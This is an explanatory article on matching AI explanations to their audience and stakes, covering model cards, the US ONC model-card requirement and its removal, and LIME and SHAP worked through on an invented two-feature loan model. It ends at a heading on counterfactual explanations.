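# Matching Explanations of AI Systems to the Reader and the Stakes: From Model Cards to Post-Hoc Analysis

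## What does it mean to explain an AI system at different levels?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research and practice that tries to make the workings and outputs of AI systems understandable to people. An explanation may be a sentence in a refusal letter, a chart of the factors behind one prediction, a document about a system's purpose and limits, or a line-by-line review of its code. These differ in depth, which is called the explanation level. Using one word for all of them causes confusion. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, call "explanation" a suitcase word, Marvin Minsky's term for a word into which different people pack different meanings. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, surveyed about 400 contributions to the field and included the audience in their definition of explainability,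 because whether details make a model clear depends on who receives them.

### A refused loan

A bank uses a model to score loan applications, and it refuses a loan to a customer whose score falls on the wrong side of its cut-off. Four people then ask why the loan was refused.

The applicant wants to know what in their file led to the refusal and whether they could get a different answer next time. They may also suspect unfair treatment. The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the model's recommendation, so they need to know whether it makes sense for this applicant. The validation team, bank staff who test the model independently of its developers, sees the refusal as one case among thousands. They want to know what patterns the scores depend on and whether those patterns will hold next year. The auditor wants evidence that the bank built and runs the system as its documents describe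 and as the law allows.

At IBM, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) use nearly the same people in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*: a loan officer, a refused applicant and a bank executive, who each get a different kind of explanation. The officer is shown earlier applicants who resemble the current one. The applicant is shown the factors in his profile that he might change, and the executive gets a simpler model that imitates the original. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) presents the toolkit's web demo, which replaces the executive with a data scientist who has to make sure the model works before the bank deploys it.

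An explanation that helps one of these people can be useless to another. The officer may gain confidence from a comparison with similar customers. But *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) points out that a refused applicant gains little or nothing from being told their credit score resembled somebody else's, even if an engineer could learn from it.

### From application to decision

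A model of this kind is a formula that a computer has fitted to past cases. The bank starts with records of old loans, for which it knows who repaid. Each record lists input features such as income, existing debts and length of credit history. During training, a program adjusts the numbers inside the formula (its parameters) until the output matches the known outcomes as closely as possible. The trained model then turns the features of a new application into a score, here an estimate of the risk that the applicant will not repay. The bank sets a decision threshold and refuses applications that score above it.

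People at the bank choose the threshold, and their choice trades one kind of error for another. The payment-fraud model in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) catches 83% of fraudulent payments, and 71% of the payments it flags are fraudulent. A lower threshold would catch more fraud but also stop more honest customers. Loan thresholds involve the same trade-off. When an applicant scores just over the threshold, the bank refuses them partly because of their features and partly because of where it set the threshold, but an analysis of the score covers only the features.

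### Why the bank cannot just read the model

Some models are easy to read. Jung and Bracke (2019), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, compare a simple model with a straight line, where a given rise in a mortgage's interest rate always changes the predicted risk of default by the same amount. They then fitted a machine learning model to data on 6 million UK mortgages. Its predictions scatter up and down when plotted against the interest rate, because the effect of the rate varies from borrower to borrower. A reader can extend the straight line to get predictions for interest rates outside the plotted range, but would have to run the learned model to get its predictions there.

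The fraud model consists of 250 decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions up to six deep. A single payment can pass through 1,500 questions before the model adds up the results. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cites research that puts the number of rules a person can hold in mind at about seven. The fraud model far exceeds that limit, even though it is small by current standards.

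An AI system can be hard to understand even when nothing about it is secret. Sheh and Monteath (2026) observe in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that one could print every weight and activation in a neural network, or the computer's entire memory at every instruction. The printout would be a complete and accurate account of the decision, but no one could use it for any but trivial problems. Secrecy can add to the difficulty. If the bank bought its model, the bank is the deployer and the company that developed the model is the provider, which may decline to disclose how it works. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report a British survey in which half the respondents only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because those came from third parties.

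### Facts about the system and reasons for a decision

An explanation of an AI system can be documentation or a rationale. Documentation describes what the system is for, what data its developers used, how well it performed in tests, and who is responsible for it. A rationale gives the reasons for a particular output. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, similarly distinguishes process-based explanations, which concern how an organisation designed and governs its system, from outcome-based ones, which concern what happened in a particular case.

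The bank can finish the model's documentation before the first customer applies, and every customer would get the same version, whereas a rationale depends on the applicant and can't be written until there is a decision. So if a customer asks "why did you refuse me?", a description of the model may be accurate without answering the question. An auditor who needs to know where the training data came from would not find out from individual rationales, even a thousand of them.

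According to the ICO, a person can use a rationale to challenge a decision, or to change something and try again. A purely technical rationale may not be enough for a challenge. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives the example of an explanation in which an age of 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. That figure describes the model's behaviour, but not whether the bank should have counted age against the applicant. Górski argues that a refused consumer is also owed a justification that addresses this question by appealing to legal and social norms. The figure is still useful because without it the applicant might never learn that age played a part.

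### Local or global, post-hoc or built in

A local explanation covers a single output, and a global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour. The applicant needs a local explanation, while the validation team mostly needs a global one. Local explanations can be combined into a global one, as Jung and Bracke did by averaging the drivers behind thousands of individual predictions. Inferring a local explanation from a global one is risky, and so is generalising from one case. Credit history can be the main factor in one refusal without being the main factor for everybody.

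People easily draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine participants about local explanations of a model that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. The participants mostly read the explanations correctly, but when they wanted to know something the explanations did not cover, they often made up a plausible answer from what was on the screen without noticing. This sample was small, but the researchers then tested a remedy online with 316 people. A chatbot that pointed out the limits of the explanation, and then supplied another one suited to the question, significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions.

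Explanations also differ in where they come from. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read directly, such as a short list of rules or a points score. For more complex models, analysts use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training, often by changing the inputs and recording how the output responds. The terminology is inconsistent. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "interpretability" for how a model arrived at an output and "explainability" for why, and they note that the American standards body NIST uses the terms the other way round.

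### Faithful or merely convincing

A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model it describes, and the two may not match. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. To show how far faithfulness and plausibility can diverge, they describe a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model computes anything.

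An explanation can also look absurd but be faithful, and such explanations are often informative. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a prize-winning image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark that appeared on many of the horse photographs. A validation team would want an explanation that points to the watermark.

The danger for the applicant is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Suppose the refusal letter blames a short credit history, but the score actually depended on the applicant's postcode. The letter sounds reasonable, so the applicant spends two years building up a credit record, applies again and is refused again. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this combination may be the worst case when an explanation has legal consequences, and give the example of a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending.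 Recipients cannot be expected to catch the error. Sheh and Monteath point out that infinitely many explanations fit any one decision but only one matches the process behind it, and that an end user may be unable to tell which kind they have. Gilpin and colleagues cite the psychologist Ellen Langer's 1978 finding that people will accept empty information if it has the form of an explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn against taking it on trust that a model is inherently interpretable, so the bank may not avoid the problem just by choosing a model with that label. Researchers treated attention weights, numbers inside a language model that seem to show which words it draws on, as interpretable by design until later tests cast doubt on them. Jacovi and Goldberg also think post-hoc methods can't be strictly faithful in practice, because any simplification loses something, and would rather measure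 how faithful an explanation is for a given model and type of case. A points score with a dozen lines is much more clearly interpretable than attention weights, since anyone can redo the sum.

### Five layers

In order of depth, the explanations available in the loan case are these:

1. A notice that the bank uses AI. From this the applicant learns that a model played a part in the refusal, and so that there is something to ask about.
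2. A model card, a short structured document on a model's purpose, data, measured performance and limits. With it the loan officer can check whether the model suits this type of loan and customer.
3. A plain reason for the decision. It can give the applicant the main facts that counted against them, or a change that would have led to approval (a counterfactual explanation).
4. A post-hoc technical analysis. Using a feature attribution method such as SHAP, which gives each input a number for its share in an output, the validation team can see what drove this score and whether the same features drive the others.
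5. A full audit of code, data and model. This can settle for the auditor whether the system that refused the applicant works as the bank claims.

Dupont, Fliche and Yang (2020) describe such an audit in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, a discussion paper from the French banking supervisor. The auditor reads the source code and examines the data, then also tests the system from outside by comparing it with a rival model and feeding it datasets the auditor has put together.

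Dupont and colleagues have their own four-level scale, and they stress that a level describes an explanation, not a model. A bank with a small decision tree could spell out every branch or state only that it uses a decision tree with certain inputs. The layers also depend on one another. The plain reason in the letter is often a simplified version of the technical analysis, so if the analysis is unfaithful, the letter will be too, however well written.

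### Reader and stakes

Who should get which layer? Two answers recur in the literature, and much of the evidence on explanation bears on one or the other.

The depth of an explanation should depend on who will read it. Samek and Müller would tell a patient something simple, such as that their blood sugar is too high, and would give medical staff the unusual relation between several blood values. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote similar advice from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors that auditors should get more comprehensive technical information than policyholders. They add that most existing requirements don't distinguish between audiences in this way.

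The other answer is that the depth of an explanation should depend on the stakes, or criticality, meaning how severe and how likely the harm is if the system errs. Samek and Müller note that not much happens if a translation program produces an ungrammatical sentence, and few people need to know why it did. They set a much higher standard where a single wrong decision can endanger life or lose large sums of money. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues likewise suggest that supervisors should demand more explainability as a use becomes more critical.

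Dupont and colleagues treat recipient and risk as separate factors, which is sensible because the two can conflict. Gilpin and colleagues describe the patient as having higher personal stakes and less medical knowledge than the doctor. The patient would therefore get the shallowest explanation if depth depended on the reader's knowledge, but the deepest if it depended on the stakes. The refused applicant is in the same position. They may lose the chance to buy a home, far more than the loan officer stands to lose, and they are the least able of the four to use an audit file.

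Even a high-stakes decision may not need an explanation. *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), suggests that explainability may matter much less than predictive power when a critically ill person needs an accurate diagnosis.

One could try to satisfy both claims by letting the stakes determine how thoroughly a qualified person examines the system, and letting the reader determine the form of the explanation. The applicant would then get a two-sentence explanation backed by an audit. This works only if the two sentences are faithful to what the model computed. Someone else has to check that, because the applicant, who has the most at stake, cannot.

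## What do model cards tell a reader, and what do they leave out?

The model card is the shallowest layer of explanation after a bare notice that the bank uses AI, and the first that contains facts someone could check. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format after a run of failures that came to light only once people were using the systems. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition software did not detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Any documentation supplied with these models gave buyers very little warning of such problems.

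The proposed card is one to two pages long. Its intended readers include software developers, regulators, and the people a model affects, who might use it to understand the model or seek a remedy.

### The nine sections

The card opens with *Model Details*, which covers who built the model and when, its version and type, and where to send questions. *Intended Use* describes the purposes and users the developers had in mind and lists out-of-scope uses, an idea that Mitchell and colleagues took from the warning labels on food and toys.

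The next sections describe how the developers tested the model. *Factors* lists what might change its performance, such as the group a person belongs to, the camera that took a picture or the lighting. Developers should state which factors matter and which ones they tested, and explain any difference. *Metrics* gives the performance measures and the decision threshold, with the reasons for choosing them. *Evaluation Data* and *Training Data* describe the data used to test and train the model. If the training data is confidential, Mitchell and colleagues ask for at least the basic distribution of groups in it.

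*Quantitative Analyses* contains the results, with confidence intervals where possible. *Ethical Considerations* covers sensitive data, possible harms and what the developers did about them. *Caveats and Recommendations* covers remaining concerns, such as a group missing from the test data. Developers can adapt this list. Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding the output of interpretability methods, so a card may also include a global explanation of the model.

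### Why the results are broken down by group

A model can perform well on average but badly for some of the people it is used on. Mitchell and colleagues compare this with car safety. Crash testers adopted dummies with typically female characteristics only after research showed that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side-impact crashes.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also recommends reporting results for combinations of groups. It gives the example of a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of not hiring Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so separate figures for women and for Black people would have shown nothing wrong.

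Mitchell and colleagues filled in a sample model card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card shows that when the program reported a smile on an older man, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. The program also missed more of men's real smiles than women's.

Different readers care most about different kinds of error. People who run a surveillance system may worry most about the suspects it misses, while the people under surveillance worry about false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend reporting every error rate and explaining which ones the developers prioritized.

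### A card for the loan model

Here is a short card for the model that refused the loan. All the figures are invented.

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model Details | Default-risk model for personal loans, version 3, built by the bank's modelling team in January 2025. Several hundred decision trees. |
| Intended Use | Helping loan officers decide on personal loans. Out of scope: mortgages, business loans, refusals without human review. |
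| Factors | Tested: age and length of credit history. Relevant but untested: ethnicity, which the bank does not record. |
| Metrics | Share of good borrowers refused and share of defaulters approved, at a threshold of 15% estimated risk. |
| Evaluation Data | 20,000 loans granted in 2022, of which 2,000 ended in default. |
| Training Data | 150,000 loans granted from 2016 to 2021. |
| Quantitative Analyses | The model would have refused 8% of the borrowers who repaid and approved 40% of those who defaulted. |
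| Ethical Considerations | A wrongful refusal can cost someone a car or a home repair. Loan officers can overrule the model. |
| Caveats and Recommendations | The data cover only people to whom the bank lent. Retest if unemployment or interest rates change sharply. |

The quantitative section would also include a breakdown of the 18,000 borrowers who repaid:

| Group | Borrowers who repaid | Wrongly refused | Rate |
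|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or over, long credit history | 12,000 | 720 | 6% |
| 30 or over, short credit history | 2,000 | 180 | 9% |
| Under 30, long credit history | 2,000 | 180 | 9% |
| Under 30, short credit history | 2,000 | 360 | 18% |
| All | 18,000 | 1,440 | 8% |

If the bank had looked at age alone, it would have found that the model wrongly refused 13.5% of good borrowers under 30 (540 of 4,000). It would have found the same rate for good borrowers with short credit histories if it had looked at history alone. Only by combining the two would it have found that the rate was 18% for those under 30 with short histories, three times the rate for older borrowers with long histories.

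The overall rate of 8% is easy to misread. It is the share of good borrowers that the model refused, but a refused applicant would want to know what share of refused applicants were good borrowers. The model refused 1,440 people who repaid and 1,200 who defaulted, so 55% of its refusals were mistakes. Both figures are correct and come from the same test, but most readers would think much better of the model if the card reported only the first.

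The caveat about the data also matters because the bank has repayment records only for people it lent to. The card therefore contains no direct evidence about people the bank would have turned away under its previous rules. The loan officer can't do much about this, but it gives the validation team a specific problem to investigate.

### Datasheets and FactSheets

Gebru and colleagues proposed a companion document called the datasheet for datasets, which describes how a dataset was put together and its intended use. The name comes from electronics, where manufacturers publish datasheets on how a component behaves under different test conditions. A datasheet for the bank's repayment records would explain which loans are in them and why the refused applicants are missing. That would help anyone who wanted to train another model on the same records. But a datasheet does not bring together the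 results of a model's evaluations, as *EvalCards* (2025) notes in a comparison of such documents.

IBM's FactSheets cover a whole AI service, which may combine several models. The bank's lending service might include an identity check and a fraud model as well as the default model, and any of them could stop an application. A FactSheet would therefore describe more of what the applicant dealt with than a model card would. According to *EvalCards*, though, readers may struggle to separate evidence about the underlying model from facts about the service around it. *EvalCards* also finds that the original model card has no dedicated place for safety tests of general-purpose models. Developers of the largest models publish longer system cards.

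### What published cards contain

Most evidence about real model cards comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) examined all 74,970 model repositories on the site as of October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, or 42.8%, had a card, but those repositories accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The most downloaded models also had longer cards. This doesn't show that cards attract users, because developers may document popular models more carefully.

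Cards have since become more common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of models on the site had one. The median card was about 238 words, well short of the one to two pages that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind, and the shortest had 11 characters. The number of models with cards is therefore a poor measure of how many have useful documentation.

Developers tend to leave out the sections of a model card that a cautious reader needs. Liang and colleagues found that the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation were among the least often filled in, according to a review of such studies in *ES-Trace* (2026). *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, the computing power it needs and evaluation metrics. Roughly 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses, and only about 20% had anything on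 interpretability.

These two studies seem to disagree about evaluation, but they may both be right, because their samples differ greatly in size and naming a metric is easier than completing an evaluation section. A card that gives one accuracy figure has an entry under metrics, but it lacks the breakdown by group that was the main point of the original proposal.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) scored 97,940 AI bills of materials, which are structured inventories of what went into an AI system. The inventories were generated from Hugging Face repositories, and their average score was 54 out of 100. The part that covers model card documentation had the lowest average, at under 20%. Some of the gap may come from the method, because information is harder to extract automatically from free text than from fixed fields.

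A complete card can still be wrong. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research on model reuse that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and what others got when they deployed the models. Counting filled sections doesn't reveal this gap. It is also unclear how far any of these results apply to a bank's internal documents, because a bank has a validation team that can send back an incomplete card, while many people who upload a model to Hugging Face have no obligation to document it.

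### Can non-experts use a card?

*Interactive Model Cards* (2022) compared a static card with an interactive version, first with experts and then with analysts who were not machine learning experts. Neither version was clearly better, and both groups liked some features of each. Visual cues, warnings, prompts and other guiding elements, which the researchers added after suggestions from the first study, helped the non-experts understand the information. Many of these elements were not interactive, so a developer could add them to an ordinary document with little effort.

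The non-experts in this study still worked with data, including one who was an analytics solutions developer in retail. They resemble a bank's loan officers or business managers more than its loan applicants, and a card that they can follow may still confuse someone who has never seen an error rate. The findings are also themes drawn from participants' responses, which are weaker evidence than a test of whether people with a card choose better models or catch more mistakes.

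A more recent proposal, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), combines a reporting format with records of individual test runs and information about the benchmarks used, and varies what it displays by type of reader. Its comparison of earlier formats found none that did all of this. For the loan model, the officer might see the warning about young borrowers with short histories, while the validation team might see the full table and the data behind it.

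### A requirement that US regulators introduced and then withdrew

American hospitals provide the largest practical trial of model cards so far. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic health record software. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. In its HTI-1 rule, ONC (2024) revised the certification criteria for decision support tools, which include predictive models that warn of sepsis or estimate a patient's risk of returning to hospital.

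From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give its users 31 "source attributes". These amounted to a model card, covering the tool's developer and funder, its intended and out-of-scope uses, the data behind it, its known risks, and how well it performed. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the software had to show users a plain-language description on the screen or link to one. The health department wanted clinical users to be able to judge whether an algorithm was fair, valid, effective and safe.

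ONC changed its mind within a year, and in December 2025 it proposed another rule, HTI-5, which would cut 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One revision would "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to ONC's summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Software developers had told ONC that most clinicians lacked the time or the technical background to use the information during care. ONC knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at a source attribute, or that the requirement had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data.

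When ONC wrote HTI-1, it estimated that better choices of sepsis tools alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it later concluded that such benefits were not appearing. Developers also complained that the requirement applied to certified record software but not to many other companies selling similar AI. ONC also cited a January 2025 presidential order directing agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

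The California Attorney General's Office (2026) objected to removing the requirements and compared the source attributes to a nutrition label. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability*, a legal commentary, described the requirements as narrow but among the only federal transparency safeguards for AI in healthcare. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the final rule. Some commenters argued that the people who mainly needed the cards had always been the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, rather than clinicians. These teams decide whether to adopt a tool and later compare its performance with the vendor's promises.

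ONC went ahead anyway and issued the final rule in October 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that it removes 14 criteria instead of the 34 first proposed. ONC did not keep the model cards. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, gives the expected saving from the whole rule as $1.55 billion. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. After that, hospitals that want the information will have to ask for it, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts.

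ONC's evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one it drew. The claim that clinicians seldom read documentation while treating a patient is plausible, even though it came from companies that wanted the requirement removed. But public evidence could also be absent after less than a year because nobody had published figures on use. And a card can do some good without many readers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers who have to report results by group may find and fix problems before release, and a count of how often clinicians opened the card would miss this benefit. The defenders' claim about procurement teams is reasonable too, but it concerns who ought to benefit, and examples of hospitals that rejected a tool because of its card would make it more convincing.

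This suggests that a card is most useful to the bank before it starts using the model. A loan officer with a customer waiting is in much the same position as the clinician, and would probably get more from one warning on the screen than from a separate nine-section document.

### What a card cannot tell the applicant

The people who write a model card usually have an interest in how the model looks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creators, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They recommended using cards alongside other checks, such as third-party audits.

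Cards also go out of date. Mitchell and colleagues' second sample card covers two versions of a program that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later one did much better, so a reader with the wrong version of the card would be misinformed. The loan model was tested on data from 2022, and a rise in unemployment could raise its error rates above those on the card, even if the model itself doesn't change.

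Records of actual use can show results that a card written before launch cannot include. Nonalgorithmic describes a pilot in which Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, used AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the approval rate to 84%. The public learned this because the government kept records and a lawsuit forced their release. The bank could keep similar records of how often loan officers overrule the model and what happens to those loans.

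Even an accurate, current card describes groups rather than individuals. Using smaller groups brings the figures closer to the individual but makes them less certain. With 2,000 borrowers, the 95% confidence interval around the 18% rate of wrongful refusal runs from about 16% to 20%. With 50 borrowers it would run from about 7% to 29%, and for a group of one there is no rate to estimate.

Suppose the refused applicant is 24 and has a year of credit history. The card would give them a good reason to ask for a human review, because the model wrongly refuses people like them unusually often. But they could not learn from it whether the model was wrong about them, or what in their application raised the score. This applicant was refused because of existing debt, but another 24-year-old with an equally short history who was refused because of missed payments would get the same card.

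## How do post-hoc methods explain a single decision?

The bank can investigate one applicant's score by rerunning the model on altered versions of the application. If changing only the savings figure makes the score drop sharply, the score depends on savings. The main post-hoc methods for a single decision all build on this idea, but they differ in how they alter the inputs and summarise the results, so they suit different questions. Most need only the model's inputs and outputs, so an analyst can apply them to models that are too complex to read, such as a neural network or a combination of hundreds of decision trees.

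### A loan model with two features

Real models have too many features to work through by hand, so the examples below use an invented one, Model A, with two features, income and savings, each either low or high. A higher score is better for the applicant, unlike the risk scores in the earlier examples. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.55.

| Income | Savings | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
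| Low | Low | 0.20 | Refused |
| Low | High | 0.40 | Refused |
| High | Low | 0.50 | Refused |
| High | High | 0.90 | Approved |

The four combinations are equally common, so the average score is 0.50. The refused applicant has low income and low savings, and scores 0.20.

Even in this model, the effect of income depends on savings. A high income adds 0.30 to the score of someone with low savings, but 0.50 to the score of someone with high savings. Statisticians call this an interaction. Because of it, income has no single effect that an analyst could look up, and each method handles this differently.

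### LIME: a simple imitation of the model

Ribeiro and his co-authors introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It imitates the complex model with a simple one, called a local surrogate, that only has to be accurate for cases close to the one in question. A small enough piece of a curve looks straight, and in the same way a weighted sum of a few features may describe a complicated model well enough near one applicant. The procedure has five steps:

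1. Describe the case in terms a person can follow, such as whether a word appears in a text or whether an applicant's income is low.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by changing some of these at random.
3. Run the complex model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, so that copies close to the original count for more.
5. Fit a short weighted sum to the recorded outputs. The numbers in that sum are the explanation.

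In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the complex model, $g$ is a candidate surrogate and $\pi_x$ gives the weights from step 4. $L$ measures how badly the surrogate fits the weighted copies, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. Without the penalty, the best surrogate might be as hard to read as the model. Ribeiro and his co-authors set a limit on the number of features. In 2016 a laptop needed less than three seconds to explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 copies.

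Model A has only four possible applications, so random copies are unnecessary. Suppose the applicant's own case gets full weight, a case that differs in one feature gets half, and a case that differs in both gets a quarter. The best-fitting surrogate then starts at 0.18 and adds 0.37 for a high income and 0.27 for high savings.

These numbers depend on the weights. If all four cases count equally, the surrogate starts at 0.15 and adds 0.40 for high income and 0.30 for high savings. Someone with a high income and low savings would then score 0.55, just enough for approval, whereas Model A's score for that person is 0.50, which leads to a refusal. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that an analyst can measure how well the surrogate fits and report this with the explanation.

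LIME helps someone who wants to know which features push the score up or down for cases like this one, as the loan officer might before following the model's recommendation. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose model predicts flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can compare that with what they know about flu.

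The validation team might ask the same question to find out whether the model has learned something silly. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It got 94% of its test cases right, so its accuracy was no reason to suspect a problem, but LIME showed that one of its predictions rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

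### Saliency maps for images

A photograph has thousands of pixels but no features like income, so analysts often explain an image classifier with a saliency map, a picture that highlights the areas that most affect the output. The method in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) uses gradients, which measure how much the score for a particular label would change if each pixel changed slightly. An analyst needs access to the network's internals to calculate them. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes a more direct test, in which researchers cover one part of the image at a time and record how the output changes. LIME can produce a similar picture by greying out patches. If the bank checks identities by comparing photographs, its validation team might use a saliency map to see whether the program relies on the face or the background. The map shows where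 the important pixels are, but not what about them mattered. Ribeiro and colleagues note that no selection of patches could explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is everywhere in the picture.

### SHAP: dividing up the gap from the average

LIME's results depend on weights the analyst has to choose. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, started instead from the properties a good attribution should have, and arrived at SHAP. It uses the Shapley value, a 1953 idea from game theory for sharing a payout among players who earned it together. *Shapley Values*, a textbook chapter, applies this to a prediction by treating the applicant's feature values as the players and the difference between the applicant's score and the average score as the payout. SHAP is therefore suited to explaining why this score is so far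 from the average, which is the question the validation team is most likely to ask.

For someone who knows nothing about the applicant, the best guess at the score is the average, 0.50. As this person learns the applicant's features one at a time, they update the guess.

If they learn about income first, the score must be either 0.20 or 0.40, so their guess falls to 0.30, a change of -0.20. Learning about savings then lowers it to 0.20, a change of -0.10. But if they learn about savings first, the score could be 0.20 or 0.50, so their guess falls to 0.35, and savings and income each account for -0.15. There is no reason to prefer one order, so SHAP averages each feature's changes over all of them.

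| Order | Income | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | -0.20 | -0.10 | -0.30 |
| Savings first | -0.15 | -0.15 | -0.30 |
| Average of the two (SHAP) | -0.175 | -0.125 | -0.30 |

With more features the calculation is the same but there are more orders. The general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[\,v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\,\bigr]$$

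Here $\phi_i$ is the share of feature $i$, $F$ is the set of all features, and $S$ is a group of features that the person knows before learning $i$. The term $v(S)$ is the expected score given that group, so the square bracket is the change in the expected score when the person learns $i$. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. A feature's share is therefore the average change it makes to the expected score, over every order in which someone could learn the features.

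For income in Model A, $S$ is either empty or contains only savings, and each happens in half of the orders:

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.30 - 0.50) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.20 - 0.35) = -0.175$$

Whatever the order, the guess begins at the average and ends at the applicant's actual score. The shares therefore always add up to the score minus the average score:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - E[f(X)]$$

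For the applicant, -0.175 and -0.125 add up to -0.30, which is 0.20 minus 0.50. Lundberg and Lee call this sum rule local accuracy. They also require that a feature missing from the input gets a share of zero, and that a feature's share does not go down if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They show that, among methods that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet all three requirements. LIME with its usual weights fails local accuracy here, since the first surrogate above put the applicant at 0.18, while Model A gives 0.20. Lundberg and Lee also found a set of weights with which LIME's own procedure produces Shapley values.

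The full calculation becomes impractical as features are added, because two features form four groups but 20 form more than a million. Software therefore works with a sample of the groups or uses shortcuts for particular types of model. Many of these approximations assume that the features are independent. This assumption holds for Model A, where all four combinations are equally common, but in real data people with high incomes tend to have more savings.

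### Compared with whom?

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, by Nair, Feng and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo (2022), compares a refused applicant with one whom the bank would approve, instead of with the average applicant. In Model A, the approved applicant must have high income and high savings, which give a score of 0.90. The calculation needs only the four scores in the first table. Having a low income instead of a high one lowers the score by 0.30 when savings are low and by 0.50 when savings are high, so income's share is the average, -0.40. The same calculation for savings gives -0.30. Together, the two shares make up the whole difference of -0.70 between the two applicants.

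Income still comes first, but both shares are more than twice as large as before. Both sets of numbers are correct. The first explains why the applicant scored below average, and the second explains why they scored below someone who got a loan. The second seems closer to what a refused applicant wants to know, since an average applicant to Model A doesn't get a loan either.

The bank also has to choose which kind of approved applicant to use as the reference. Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly pick one with values at or near the maximum, and suggest that something like the median might be more reasonable. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a reference just above the approval threshold, because it represents the standard the applicant failed to meet. This is the better choice for a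 refusal letter, because a comparison with an ideal customer would mostly show how the applicant differs from people who easily got a loan.

### Counterfactual explanations: what would have led to approval

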